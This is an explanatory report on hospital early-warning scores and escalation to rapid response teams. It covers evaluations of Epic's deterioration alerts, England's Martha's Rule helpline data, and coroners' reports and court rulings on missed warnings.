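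A harmful reluctance to call would eventually raise deaths, so data on deaths could settle the matter. The estimated effect on deaths is close to zero, but the study was too small to rule out a change of 5 points either way. Adding deaths to the main outcome also reduced the estimated benefit from 10.4 to 7.0 points. One possible reason is that some huddles ended in a decision, made with the family, to keep a dying patient on the ward. Such a patient would have no escalation to count in the main outcome but would be counted once deaths were added. The two analyses also used slightly different ranges of scores, so the difference between the estimates may not be meaningful.

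Fitzpatrick, Guck and Van de Louw (2018), in *Impact of Rothman index on delay of ICU transfer*, avoided some of this difficulty by choosing outcomes for which a prompt transfer counts in a programme's favour. After Penn State's hospital introduced the Rothman Index, they looked at how long deteriorating cancer patients waited for a transfer to intensive care and how ill they were on arrival.

Stanford originally planned a stepped-wedge study of six units, in which units start one after another and those still waiting serve as controls (*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*). The published analysis instead covers four units and estimates the effect only for patients whose highest score was near 65, so it cannot show whether the alert helped those who reached 80. Gallo and colleagues suspect that doctors would already have recognised many of these patients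 as deteriorating.

### Alerts straight to the team in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, sends EDI alerts directly to its response teams' phones. In July, *NEJM AI* published a study of the alerts by Nahass, Hanna and colleagues, covering 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. According to the hospital system's announcement (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026), deaths fell and the share of stays with a response team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

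*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), a trade-press article, reports that a score above 60 sends a message to the rapid response team unless the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. RWJBarnabas leaders chose to notify the team rather than the bedside nurse or attending doctor to avoid delay and extra paperwork, according to a 2024 interview in Becker's Hospital Review, *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*.

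An alert does not always lead to a visit. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes the alert as automatically activating the team, yet 62.5% of high-risk stays had no team call even with the system running. The hold-back rules explain some of these. In others, the team presumably looked at the record and decided not to go.

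The benefit is also smaller than it first appears. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death fell by 18%, which Pennic reports as an 18% fall in mortality. Odds are deaths divided by survivors, and when deaths are common, the odds change proportionally more than the death rate does. An 18% cut in the odds lowers a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, which is 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, compared with 4.5 in the raw figures.

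Even a fall of 3.3 deaths per 100 patients is a lot to attribute to the extra team calls, which reached about 12 more patients in every 100. If those patients had the average risk of dying and the calls had prevented all their deaths, deaths would have fallen by 2.8 per 100. The extra patients may have been sicker than average, and the alert may have brought the team sooner to patients whom staff would have called about anyway, but other changes probably contributed. The researchers credit staff education, greater awareness and the alerts in the record as well as the messages to the team. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

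The health system began a pilot of the alerts at its flagship hospital in May 2023, added three more hospitals later that year and went live everywhere in March 2024. Hospitals that started last could provide a comparison for death rates without the alerts, as they did at Kaiser. But most of the 11 hospitals seem to have started at about the same time, so it would be hard to separate the programme's effect from that of anything else that changed across the system that spring.

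One such change was already under way at RWJBarnabas, which was still installing Epic's record system and expected to finish in October 2024. Staff may miss things at first while learning a new record system and then improve, which would lower deaths with or without an alert.

The mix of patients counted as high-risk could also have changed. Patients entered the study because of their EDI score, which depends on what staff record. If trained staff charted more fully, some less ill patients might have crossed 60, lowering the group's death rate without saving anyone. Adjusting for how ill patients were should remove part of this effect. The study also counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went to a hospice sooner would count as a survivor. Kaiser's count of deaths within 30 days avoids that problem.

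Pennic argues that the steady rate of intensive care transfers proves that early visits prevented unnecessary transfers. But the rate would also have stayed steady if many of the extra calls had been to patients who did not need intensive care. The hospitals were evaluating their own programme, although statisticians at Rutgers, the partner university, took part in the published analysis. Before any peer review, Andy Anderson, the system's chief medical and quality officer and a co-author of the study, told Becker's Hospital Review that the programme had saved about 100 lives.

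### Who acts first, and what each comparison can isolate

The strictest test of an alert is an earlier randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which software sent alerts to a rapid response team for some patients and withheld them for others. According to Escobar's summary, patients whose alerts reached staff had shorter stays but were no less likely to go to intensive care or die.

| Programme | Who acts first on the alert | What the researchers compared | Deaths | Transfers to intensive care |
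|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | A remote nurse, then the response nurse | Hospitals with and without the programme | Lower | Lower |
| RWJBarnabas | The response team | Patients before and after the alerts | Lower | No significant rise |
| Stanford | The patient's nurse and doctors together | Patients just above and below the threshold | No clear change | No clear change |
| Kollef and colleagues | The response team | Patients assigned at random | No change | No change |

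RWJBarnabas and Kollef's trial both sent the alert to the response team, but only RWJBarnabas reported fewer deaths, so who acts first does not explain the pattern. Yale New Haven Hospital also sends its Rothman Index alerts to the response team, but neither result can be assumed to apply there. Alerts sent only to the ward nurse have the worst record, since nurses mostly ignored the NEWS pop-ups in the study by Bedoya and colleagues.

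The results line up better with the type of comparison. The Kaiser and RWJBarnabas studies measured the effect of the whole programme, including dedicated staff, training and managers' attention. The Stanford study compared patients treated by the same trained nurses and doctors, and Kollef's trial assigned alerts patient by patient. These comparisons remove most of the effect of training, but they can hide a real benefit. If nurses who had learned to look for deterioration also watched patients scoring 64 more carefully, the gap at 65 would understate what the programme did. The Stanford study was also too small to rule out the fall in deaths that RWJBarnabas reported, which lies well within its interval of 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher.

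Unlike the other studies, the CONCERN trial both assigned hospital units at random and found fewer deaths in those using its score, but it did not test a second score shown in the same way.

None of these studies compared the score with another way of choosing patients while keeping the responders the same. A response nurse who visited the patients with the highest NEWS, or those whom ward nurses worried about most, might save as many lives as one who followed the EDI. A trial could test this by randomly assigning patients within Kaiser's hospitals to one method or the other, with the same nurses responding to both, but Escobar says that Kaiser had neither the technical means nor the approval to randomise individual patients during the study. Escobar adds that randomising them has since become feasible.

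## What happens when patients and families can call for a review themselves?

Since 2024, hospitals in England have been introducing Martha's Rule, a scheme that lets patients and their families phone for an urgent review by clinicians outside the patient's own team. By March 2026 the hospitals had received 13,481 calls. About a third concerned a patient who was getting worse, and most of those patients had an early-warning score too low to trigger a review. Nobody has compared these patients with similar patients at hospitals without the scheme, so the number of lives it has saved is unknown.

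### Martha Mills

Martha Mills was 13 when she fell off her bike in 2021 and injured her pancreas. She developed sepsis in the care of King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust in London and died that August. Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, have said staff repeatedly dismissed their concerns that she was getting worse, according to LBC's *Martha’s Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England*.

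The inquest ended in February 2022. According to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), the coroner found that staff had not referred Martha promptly to paediatric intensive care, and that she would probably have survived with quick referral and appropriate treatment. Some news reports drop the word "probably", but coroners decide such questions on the balance of probabilities, so the finding means that survival was more likely than not.

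Martha Mills's parents had told the staff treating her that they were worried. In September 2023 they began campaigning for patients and families to be able to request a review from a different team. The government committed to the idea within weeks, and NHS England began to implement it in February 2024.

### What the rule requires

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) sets out the three parts:

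- Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answers in a structured way.
- Any member of staff can ask a different team for a review, at any time, if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.
- Patients, families and carers can use the same route, which hospitals must advertise.

The reviewer should be a suitably skilled clinician who is independent of the patient's team, in practice often someone from the critical care outreach team. The reviewer assesses the patient or finds the right specialist, and should explain the result to the person who called. Families cannot use the rule to insist on a particular test or treatment. Penningtons Manches Cooper stresses that it is not a general second-opinion service, although the press often describes it as one.

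Other countries had similar schemes first. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Shadyside hospital introduced Condition H (for "help") in 2005 to let patients and relatives summon a rapid response team. Queensland's Ryan's Rule is named after Ryan Saunders, a two-year-old who died in 2007 of an infection that doctors had not diagnosed. Families there speak first to a nurse or doctor, then to the nurse in charge, and if they are still worried they phone a state-wide health line to request a review. In England, the Royal Berkshire Hospital in Reading started Call 4 Concern around 2010, which gave relatives a direct number for the outreach team.

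Martha's Rule adds the daily question, which does not depend on patients or relatives being willing to complain. The Welsh Government planned to introduce its own scheme, also named Call4Concern, by the end of 2026, according to Social Care Today's *Martha’s rule implemented across all acute hospitals in England* (2025).

### How far the rollout has got

The first 143 sites began using Martha’s Rule in May 2024, and NHS England extended the programme to the remaining acute hospitals from April 2025. That September, *Martha’s Rule rolled out to all acute hospitals* (2025) reported a total of 210 sites, but some hospitals still had the rule only on certain wards. A year later, *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reported 221 sites, and NHS England expected to finish the inpatient rollout during 2026/27.

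Hospitals are also due to extend the rule to emergency departments, maternity wards and neonatal units by March 2028. The plans for emergency departments cover waiting rooms and corridors, where patients may wait hours between observations. NHS England says a pilot at seven trusts showed the rule could work there without extra clinical staff. But the trusts received only 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026, or about three every two months at each trust, so the pilot gives little evidence of the workload at a department where most people in the waiting room know the number.

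### Who calls, and about what

Families and carers make most of the calls, but calls from staff are about twice as likely to concern a deteriorating patient.

| Caller | Calls to March 2026 | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

The reviewer decides whether a call was about deterioration. NHS England defines deterioration broadly, so it can include not eating or a relative's report that the patient's behaviour has changed. Of the 4,336 deterioration calls, 42% ended with advice and no change to the patient's care.

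Most of the other 9,145 calls were about something that mattered to the patient's treatment. In 37%, the caller raised a clinical concern, such as a delayed scan, a late medicine or the management of a long-term illness. Another 37% were about communication, including plans for discharge. The rest were non-clinical concerns, calls that staff passed on to another service, and miscellaneous matters.

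NHS England's releases also show that the mix is changing. The table shows the differences between successive running totals, using Penningtons Manches Cooper's breakdown of the figures to July 2026.

| Period | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share | Transfers of care per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to December 2025 | 10,119 | 3,457 | 34% | 28 |
| January and February 2026 | 2,182 | 590 | 27% | 39 |
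| March 2026 | 1,180 | 289 | 24% | 50 |
| April to July 2026 | 5,696 | 1,324 | 23% | 44 |

Calls rose from about 1,090 a month at the start of 2026 to about 1,420 that spring and summer, but calls about deterioration rose by only about 12%, and most of the increase came from calls about other things. NHS England's *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing one release with another, partly because hospitals can resubmit their data, so the exact shares are uncertain. However, revisions have hardly changed the running totals of calls, and the share of calls about deterioration has kept falling over several releases. Families who are worried but not desperate may have begun to call, or hospitals that joined later may classify calls differently.

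### What "potentially life-saving" means

NHS England uses the phrase "potentially life-saving interventions" for calls after which the patient moved to a higher level of care. *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026) reported 446 of them by December 2025. The total reached 574 by March 2026, under the heading "transfers of care", and 749 by July.

The detailed figures for March show what the category contains:

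| Outcome | Calls |
|---|---|
| Moved to adult or children's intensive care or high-dependency care | 200 |
| Referred to a specialist or moved to a specialist ward | 203 |
| Moved to a specialist (tertiary) centre | 55 |
| Moved to another enhanced level of care | 38 |
| "Other", a category that NHS England dropped in June 2025 | 78 |

Only about a third of these calls ended in intensive or high-dependency care. A specialist's opinion can also save a life, but many referrals are routine. The category probably leaves out some calls that did save a life, because antibiotics given for sepsis on the ward count as "other change in treatment".

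Some headlines have dropped the word "potentially". BMJ Group's *Martha's rule* had "446 lifesaving interventions" in its headline, and the BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* credited the rule with "hundreds of lives saved" in its own.

To count lives saved, researchers would need to know what would have happened without the call. Some patients would have moved to intensive care anyway, perhaps an hour later, after the next set of observations. Others died after the transfer, which the published outcomes do not record. The figures also count calls rather than patients, so a patient whose family called twice may appear twice.

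Hospital death rates would not settle the question either. England has roughly 1.5 million admissions a month, or 28.5 million over the 19 months to March 2026. Even if all 574 transfers had saved a life, they would have prevented about 2 deaths per 100,000 admissions, far too few to detect amid the ordinary variation in death rates. In a more practical study, independent doctors would read each transferred patient's notes up to the moment of the call and judge whether the ward team was already about to act. The National Institute for Health and Care Research is funding a national evaluation that will cover outcomes, staffing and resources.

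### Patients whose score was too low to trigger

From June 2025, hospitals also reported whether the patient's last early-warning score before the call would have triggered escalation. They had a score for 2,255 of the 2,386 deterioration calls in the ten months to March 2026.

| Outcome of the call | Score would have triggered | Score would not have triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of care | 90 (21%) | 254 (14%) |
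| Other change in treatment | 270 (62%) | 994 (55%) |
| Advice only | 79 (18%) | 568 (31%) |
| Total | 439 | 1,816 |

About four in five patients had a score below the trigger, and they accounted for 254 of the 344 transfers. NHS England concludes that the rule finds patients who need treatment but whom the score would have missed. This fits the Dutch findings on nurses' worry, though here the worry came mostly from relatives, who know what the patient is normally like.

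However, the figures do not show how often scores miss deterioration. People use the rule when they think nobody is responding. Patients whose high score promptly brought a doctor had less need of it, so calls will come disproportionately from patients with low scores. The last score before a call may also have been several hours old, and newer observations might have crossed the threshold. The share of patients with a triggering score rose from 19% before the call to 23% at the review, so this happened but not very often. NHS England says it does not publish the figures to compare methods of escalation.

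The smaller column is in some ways more troubling. In 439 calls, the score had already reached the level at which staff should have escalated, but a relative, patient or colleague still phoned. In 360 of these cases, the review led to a transfer or a change in treatment. The data do not show whether nobody had acted on the score or someone had but it was not enough. Either way, the call worked as a check on the ward's response to the score for these patients.

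The daily question is harder to assess. Staff had asked it in 78% of the deterioration calls, although the rule requires it for everyone. It prompted 448 calls, and 80% of those led to a transfer or another change in treatment. Some patients who say they feel worse presumably get help from their own team without a call. The helpline data leave them out, so the question may do more good than those figures suggest.

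### Workload

Outreach teams have so far received fewer helpline calls than hospitals feared. Sites that sent in data averaged about four calls a month up to March 2026, and between seven and eight in July 2026, the busiest month on record. If each review took an hour, the July workload would be about one working day for a whole hospital, far less time than responding to NEWS2 alerts would take.

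Merope Mills said in early 2026 that people were not overusing the process, and the totals support her. But they are averages, and a call at 3 am takes the only outreach nurse on duty away from other patients. Talking with a frightened family may also take much longer than an hour. Usage will grow as hospitals extend the rule to more wards.

Martha's Rule calls have about the same yield as an early-warning score. One call in 67 ended with the patient in intensive or high-dependency care, compared with one death or intensive care admission for every 52 patients whom NEWS2 flagged in Birmingham. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but a hospital that accepts NEWS2's false alarms can hardly object to this rate. More than half of the Martha's Rule calls also dealt with problems such as a delayed test, a medicine problem or poor communication, which a false alarm from a score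 does not do.

It is fair to ask whether a nurse with critical care skills should be dealing with a discharge plan. Another member of staff could take the calls and pass on only those about a patient getting worse. But a caller with no medical training might describe a serious decline badly, and the person on the phone might mistake it for a complaint.

### Who knows about the rule, and who uses it

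In a survey of 2,047 people in September 2025, 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, most of them through the news. People with higher education were four times more likely to know of it, and awareness was 40% higher in upper income groups, according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months*.

Patients from poorer areas account for a disproportionate share of deterioration calls, although one would expect better-off families to call more. Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of these calls and 21.3% of hospital care episodes, while those from the least deprived fifth accounted for 14.5% and 18.2%. This may be because people learn about the rule from posters on the ward when they need it, even if they hadn't heard of it before. But patients from poorer areas may also be sicker when they come into hospital, in which case they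 should be calling more often, and the gap may still be too small. NHS England collects deprivation data only for deterioration calls, so better-off patients may account for more of the other calls.

Other differences were modest. White patients accounted for 85.0% of deterioration calls and 83.7% of care episodes, while patients from "other" ethnic groups accounted for 2.0% of calls and 2.9% of episodes. Children under 16 were also underrepresented, at 6.7% of calls and 9.2% of episodes. None of the 323 deterioration calls about patients aged 18 or under came from the patient, even though 52 were about patients aged 16 to 18.

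An interim evaluation at three early hospitals found that the groups likely to have the most trouble using the rule include isolated people, young people without a guardian, patients with dementia or other cognitive impairments, and those who speak little English. Relatives make 72% of calls, and the daily question helps only if the patient can answer it. A confused patient without visitors therefore depends almost entirely on the staff, which is the situation the rule was meant to remedy.

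### What staff calls say about the ordinary route

Worried staff could already escalate a patient's care at any NEWS2 score, but they still made 1,781 calls to Martha's Rule helplines by February 2026. Of those calls, 61% identified a deteriorating patient. Martha's parents called this "clear evidence" that hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' resistance to being challenged affect hospital care every day.

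Their interpretation fits the London and Danish nurses' complaints about doctors. A nurse who phones the helpline has the backing of a national rule and doesn't need to argue with the registrar first. But the published data do not include whom the caller had already tried, or what grade they were. Some staff may simply have found the helpline the quickest way to reach the outreach team.

Skill is not the only reason a higher share of staff calls involve deterioration. Staff can also take other concerns elsewhere. A nurse who is unhappy about a late scan can ring the scanning department, whereas a relative has only the helpline.

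Staff calls are also rare, at about one per hospital site every seven weeks. That could mean the usual route nearly always works, or that many nurses are as reluctant to go over a doctor's head this way as any other. Hospitals could find out by asking staff callers whom they had told before calling and what the response had been.

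## Who answers for it when a warning was missed or ignored?

A coroner in England or Wales can require a hospital to explain what it will do about a missed warning, but cannot punish anyone. A civil court can award damages if the claimant proves both that the care was substandard and that better care would have changed the outcome. The second is often harder to prove. In three of the six deaths described below, the inquest either found that acting on the score would not have saved the patient or could not tell whether it would have. Hospitals have mostly responded with training and new procedures, and it is unclear whether their staff now respond faster.

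### Reports to prevent future deaths

Coroners investigate violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths, usually with a public hearing called an inquest. According to the template in the Chief Coroner's *Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), a coroner whose investigation reveals a risk of future deaths has a duty under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 to report it to whoever could act. The fault need not have caused the death being investigated.

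The recipient of a coroner's prevention of future deaths report must reply within 56 days, as NHS England's *Action to prevent future deaths reports* explains. It can decline to act if it gives its reasons. Coroners identify the concern and leave the remedy to the recipient, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's *Prevention of future deaths reports in inquests* (2025). The Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals, also receives a copy and may investigate further.

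Coroners cannot decide civil liability, but they or an inquest jury can find neglect, which means a gross failure to give basic care to a dependent person. Doughty Street Chambers reports such a finding in the case of Roxanne Brown, a mental health patient who collapsed and died in 2019. Staff had not followed the guidelines for the Modified Early Warning Score, and the coroner planned to write to the nurses' regulator about training.

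*A thematic review of Prevention of Future Death Reports*, from the law firm Capsticks, groups hospital deaths reported between March and August 2023 by theme. Such reviews cannot show how often staff miss a high score, because most missed alerts harm nobody and never reach a coroner.

### Six deaths, six faults

Paula Hughes, aged 55, went into hospital in Woolwich with a broken arm in January 2022. Staff gave her paracetamol alongside co-codamol, which also contains paracetamol, and her liver failed. Liliane Field, in *Paula Doreen* (2025), found that staff had scored her as alert when she was confused. Her NEWS2 score was therefore 3 points too low, and the right score would have brought help sooner.

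In its *Response to Prevention of Future Death Report* (2025), Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust promised refresher training for the ward and clearer guidance on recognising confusion. But the ward had already received extra training on deteriorating patients in 2022 and a month of teaching on NEWS2 in June 2024, according to NHS England (2025). Neither organisation reported whether staff scored confusion more accurately after the earlier training. NHS England suggested that relatives may notice subtle changes better than staff do, and left national training to the Royal College of Physicians.

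At Bradford Royal Infirmary, Alan Horrocks, who was 72 and had encephalitis (inflammation of the brain), scored 5 late one evening in March 2025. Staff next recorded his vital signs shortly before midday, when he scored 12. Peter Merchant, in *Alan Horrocks*, reported that the ward had gone from 27 to 33 beds that winter without extra nurses, though it was already short of them. The hospital's own investigation had found this but made no recommendations. In its reply, Bradford Teaching Hospitals (2025) apologised for not giving the inquest a clear account.

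Jeanine Huggins, a cancer patient in Norwich, twice had an early-warning score of 5 on her last evening in May 2022. Nurses neither told a doctor nor began hourly observations, as hospital guidelines required, and found her not breathing at about 2 am. A haematologist had seen her the previous morning, when her score was also 5, and thought she was improving, so the nurses may have considered that score normal for her. Samantha Goward, in *Jeanine Huggins* (2024), heard about the hospital's training on raised scores and made no formal complaint about the response. She was concerned that nobody assessed whether patients in side rooms could summon help.

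Ambulance and referral staff in south Wales lowered 78-year-old Della Calvey's early-warning score from 5 to 3 because she had COPD, although nobody knew her usual oxygen saturation. Staff persuaded her not to go to hospital, and she died of sepsis six days later, in January 2025. Caroline Saunders wrote in *Della Calvey* (2026) that she had heard such reductions were not unusual, and she called it unsafe to apply them to every COPD patient.

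The two organisations involved replied differently:

- Aneurin Bevan University Health Board (2026) now sends every COPD referral to a qualified nurse, who must record the reason for any adjustment. The nurse may not adjust the score unless the patient has documented hypercapnic respiratory failure or a known low baseline. Calvey had no known baseline.
- The Welsh Ambulance Service (2026) disputed the coroner's statement that a score of 5 would have made admission to an acute hospital mandatory. It said that no score does so, and that choosing Scale 2 for a COPD patient at risk of hypercapnia is not downgrading. The College's rule is stricter, as it requires confirmed hypercapnia.

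The ambulance service found a fault in its software, which had calculated a second score of 4 for Calvey although nobody had repeated her temperature. It is changing the software so that it will not produce a score from incomplete readings.

That change could be dangerous when a reading is missing because the patient is too ill for staff to get one. Tracey Farndon arrived at Birmingham's Queen Elizabeth Hospital at 2:17 am in April 2023, with a blood pressure probably too low to record. Staff therefore calculated no NEWS2 score and took no further observations until 7:20 am, when she scored 6. She died of septic shock that morning. Louise Hunt, in *Tracey Farndon* (2024), found neglect and an overwhelmed emergency department, and wrote to the hospital and the Secretary of State for Health. The College wants an immediate response when staff cannot get a reading, so software that withholds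 the score needs to raise an alarm.

In the sixth case, the fault was not having a score in use. Emma Serrano's coroner's report, *Dhananji Dona* (2026), as copied by InquestIQ, records that Royal Stoke University Hospital had not introduced the early-warning score for pregnant women throughout the hospital and had no plans to do so within a reasonable time. Serrano also sent the report to NHS England.

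### The 2019 investigation

A coroner investigates a single death and usually writes to the organisations involved in it. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) also started from one death but examined the early-warning score nationally. It completed the investigation in 2019, and its successor, HSSIB, publishes it as *Recognising and responding to critically unwell patients* (2021).

A 58-year-old woman came to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain 13 days after surgery for a perforated ulcer. The department used its own score, which staff called NEWS although its thresholds differed from the national ones. Staff first calculated her score at 2:10 pm, and it was 2. At triage 40 minutes earlier, her pulse was 116 and her systolic pressure was 90, which would have given her 5 on the national table.

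Her score reached 7 at 5:10 pm, when her blood pressure fell. Fluids raised the pressure and lowered the score but did not remove the cause, an obstructed bowel, and the pressure dropped again at about the time the first bag ran out. During the second bag she scored 3. Staff told the investigators that the falling score had reassured them. They sent her to a surgical ward with a porter and no clinical escort, and the handover form gave only the latest score. Ward staff could not get a blood pressure reading, and called the outreach team more than two hours after she arrived. She died early the next morning.

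The fluid chart and the score chart were on separate sheets, so the connection was easy to miss. A similar false recovery may have happened at a care home in 2023, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths report* (2023). Geoffrey Whatling scored 7, which called for an emergency ambulance, but staff rang the non-urgent 111 line and did not mention the score. His score fell to 6 and then 5, then rose to 9 or 10 two days after the first call. He died in hospital later that month.

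HSIB recommended that the Royal College of Physicians' NEWS advisory group continue to evaluate NEWS2, including:

- how consistently staff record the score, respond to it and pass it on
- how well it works in different settings and groups of patients
- whether charts and electronic records help clinicians to see trends
- the guidance and training

This asked for evaluation but did not require any change to the score. The investigators had found that nobody had formally evaluated how usable NEWS was where it had been adopted, and that hospitals might lack the staff to follow its escalation rules. In the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP welcomes recommendations for NHS trusts to use RCP's NEWS2*, the College's president, Andrew Goddard, said that the investigation "confirms the value" of NEWS2 and that the advisory group would take up the points on training and implementation. His first remark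 is generous to the score, since the death had shown how a falling total can mislead.

### A protocol as evidence in court

Most English claims over hospital care are against the NHS trust, which is legally responsible for its staff. The claimant must show that the care fell below the required standard. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), clinicians meet the standard if a responsible body of their profession would have accepted what they did. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that this professional opinion must have a logical basis.

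An escalation protocol is evidence of the standard of care, and breaching it is not automatically negligent. NEWS2 is strong evidence because acute hospitals throughout England use it, but a clinician who departs from it and records the reasons can still be following the Royal College of Physicians' guidance.

American courts have treated hospital rules in a similar way. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old lost a leg after a tight cast cut off its circulation. The Supreme Court of Illinois let the jury consider the hospital's bylaws and accreditation standards as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of proper care. It also held that the jury could have found that the nurses checked the leg too seldom. The case long predates early-warning scores, but it describes a duty to escalate. Nurses who saw the danger had to tell the doctor and, if he did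 nothing, the hospital's management.

Recording an override matters mainly because it provides proof. The Perth nurse had several reasons for calling a registrar instead of the emergency team for the autistic man with low blood pressure. If the notes state them, along with whom the nurse called and when to check again, an expert can judge whether other nurses would have done the same. If the notes are blank, the nurse must rely on memory, perhaps years later, and a judge may conclude that nobody considered the score. HSIB met this problem in a case where nobody had written down what happened. A nurse said he had shown two doctors the low blood pressure, but neither recalled hearing of the high score.

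A recorded reason for lowering a patient's score does not necessarily justify lowering it. Staff explained why they had lowered Calvey's score, but the coroner still called the practice unsafe.

A proprietary index would change some of this evidence, because software can log when it sent an alert and who opened it, making it harder for staff to say they never knew. An expert could not recompute an EDI score without Epic's unpublished coefficients, but a claimant may not need that, since the question would be what a reasonable clinician does after receiving the alert. Under Stanford's protocol, skipping the huddle would be a clear breach, but deciding against treatment after holding one would not.

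### Whether earlier help would have changed the outcome

Claimants must also prove causation, as *Bolitho* shows. A nurse twice called a senior doctor to a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, and no doctor came. The boy later suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The health authority admitted that a doctor should have attended, but the family lost because the judge accepted that the doctor would not have put in a breathing tube if she had come, and that a responsible body of doctors would have supported that choice.

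The six inquests came to varied conclusions about whether the fault mattered.

| Patient | Fault | Conclusion on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes | Confusion scored as alert | Failure to recognise and treat the overdose in time contributed to her death |
| Horrocks | No observations overnight | Earlier detection would probably not have prevented his death |
| Huggins | Score of 5 not escalated | Expert evidence was that this did not cause her death |
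| Calvey | Score lowered from 5 to 3 | She should have gone to hospital, but it was not shown that this would probably have saved her |
| Farndon | No score calculated | Neglect contributed to her death |
| Dona | Score for pregnant women not in general use | Earlier diagnosis and treatment would have saved her |

English courts do not award damages for losing a less-than-even chance of survival. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a man whose cancer was diagnosed late lost his claim for this reason. Some American states do allow damages for a lost chance, as the highest court in Massachusetts did in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008).

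Suppose a prompt response would have given a patient a 40% chance of surviving, and the delay cut it to 20%. The family would lose in England, because the patient would probably have died anyway, but in Massachusetts they could claim about a fifth of full damages. A late response may matter most for patients who were already very ill when their scores triggered an alert, and English law makes their claims the hardest to win.

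### Failure to rescue as a hospital measure

Inquests and lawsuits deal with single patients, while failure to rescue, the share of patients with a complication who die, is measured across a whole hospital. The American federal version covers surgical patients who develop one of five treatable complications: pneumonia, sepsis, a blood clot in a deep vein or the lungs, shock or cardiac arrest, and bleeding or an acute ulcer in the gut. It uses billing codes, so a hospital can calculate it without reading patients' notes.

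The death rate among surgical patients with complications depends heavily on which complications are counted. If 100 patients have complications and 10 die, the rate is 10%. If the hospital's coders start recording mild complications in another 50 patients, the rate falls to 6.7% with the same 10 deaths. If surgeons instead prevent 50 of the milder cases, the rate rises to 20%, although patients are better off.

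The measure also leaves out patients who did not have surgery, such as Farndon, who came to an emergency department with pneumonia. It does not show whether a patient met a trigger, when anyone called for help or how soon help came, so a high rate can prompt a hospital to look for escalation failures but cannot identify them.

### Paying for recorded scores and response times

From 2022 the NHS in England tied some hospital income to how hospitals responded to deteriorating patients, through an incentive scheme called Commissioning for Quality and Innovation (CQUIN). One indicator covered patients who moved unexpectedly from a ward to critical care. A case counted as a success only if the response was timely and the notes recorded the NEWS2 score, the time of escalation and the time of the response.

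Rewarding both the response and the record was sensible, because without recorded times nobody can tell whether help was late. But the indicator covered only patients who had reached critical care, so it excluded the worst failures of escalation, those in which patients died on the ward after nobody called. It also relied on the score staff had recorded. If they had scored a confused patient as alert, as they did with Hughes, the case could meet the indicator with a total 3 points too low.

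### Better response or better paperwork?

The replies to coroners contain more promises about training and procedures than about results. Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust promised to train more staff in 2026/27 than in 2025, but set no target for how accurately they would score confusion. The Welsh health board requires a written reason for adjustments. These steps may help, but a hospital can complete all of them without shortening patients' waits.

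Huggins's case shows that a completed record does not prove a check was done. On every round, staff had ticked a box to confirm that she could reach and use her call bell, but the coroner heard that on her last evening nobody had checked whether she could use it. On the English wards that Ede and colleagues observed, a doctor received a low blood pressure reading with no reason or recommendation, and the observers thought that nurses sometimes passed on information to "tick a box". Nurses who fear blame have more reason to pass on information this way, and also to call about every trigger, which adds to the false alarms.

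Accountability can nevertheless make a hospital address facts it would have left alone. Bradford's investigators had found the extra beds and missing nurses but proposed no action until the coroner asked what the hospital would do. A written reason protects its author and also lets the next shift check whether the reason still holds.

The most effective remedy in these cases may have been a software change that did not depend on anyone's memory. After Hughes's death, and before Field reported, the trust programmed its prescribing system to block most duplicate prescriptions of paracetamol. Field called its response "swift and commendable". But the block could be lost, because the trust plans to join its neighbours' shared record system in May 2027, and that system did not have the block when the trust replied.

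The replies do not show whether a coroner's report shortens the wait for help. Hospitals with electronic observations could test this by measuring the time from each trigger to the first review, before and after a report, and comparing it with the same interval at hospitals that received no report. They would also need to check a sample of scores at the bedside, because recording fewer triggers would be the quickest way to improve the figures.
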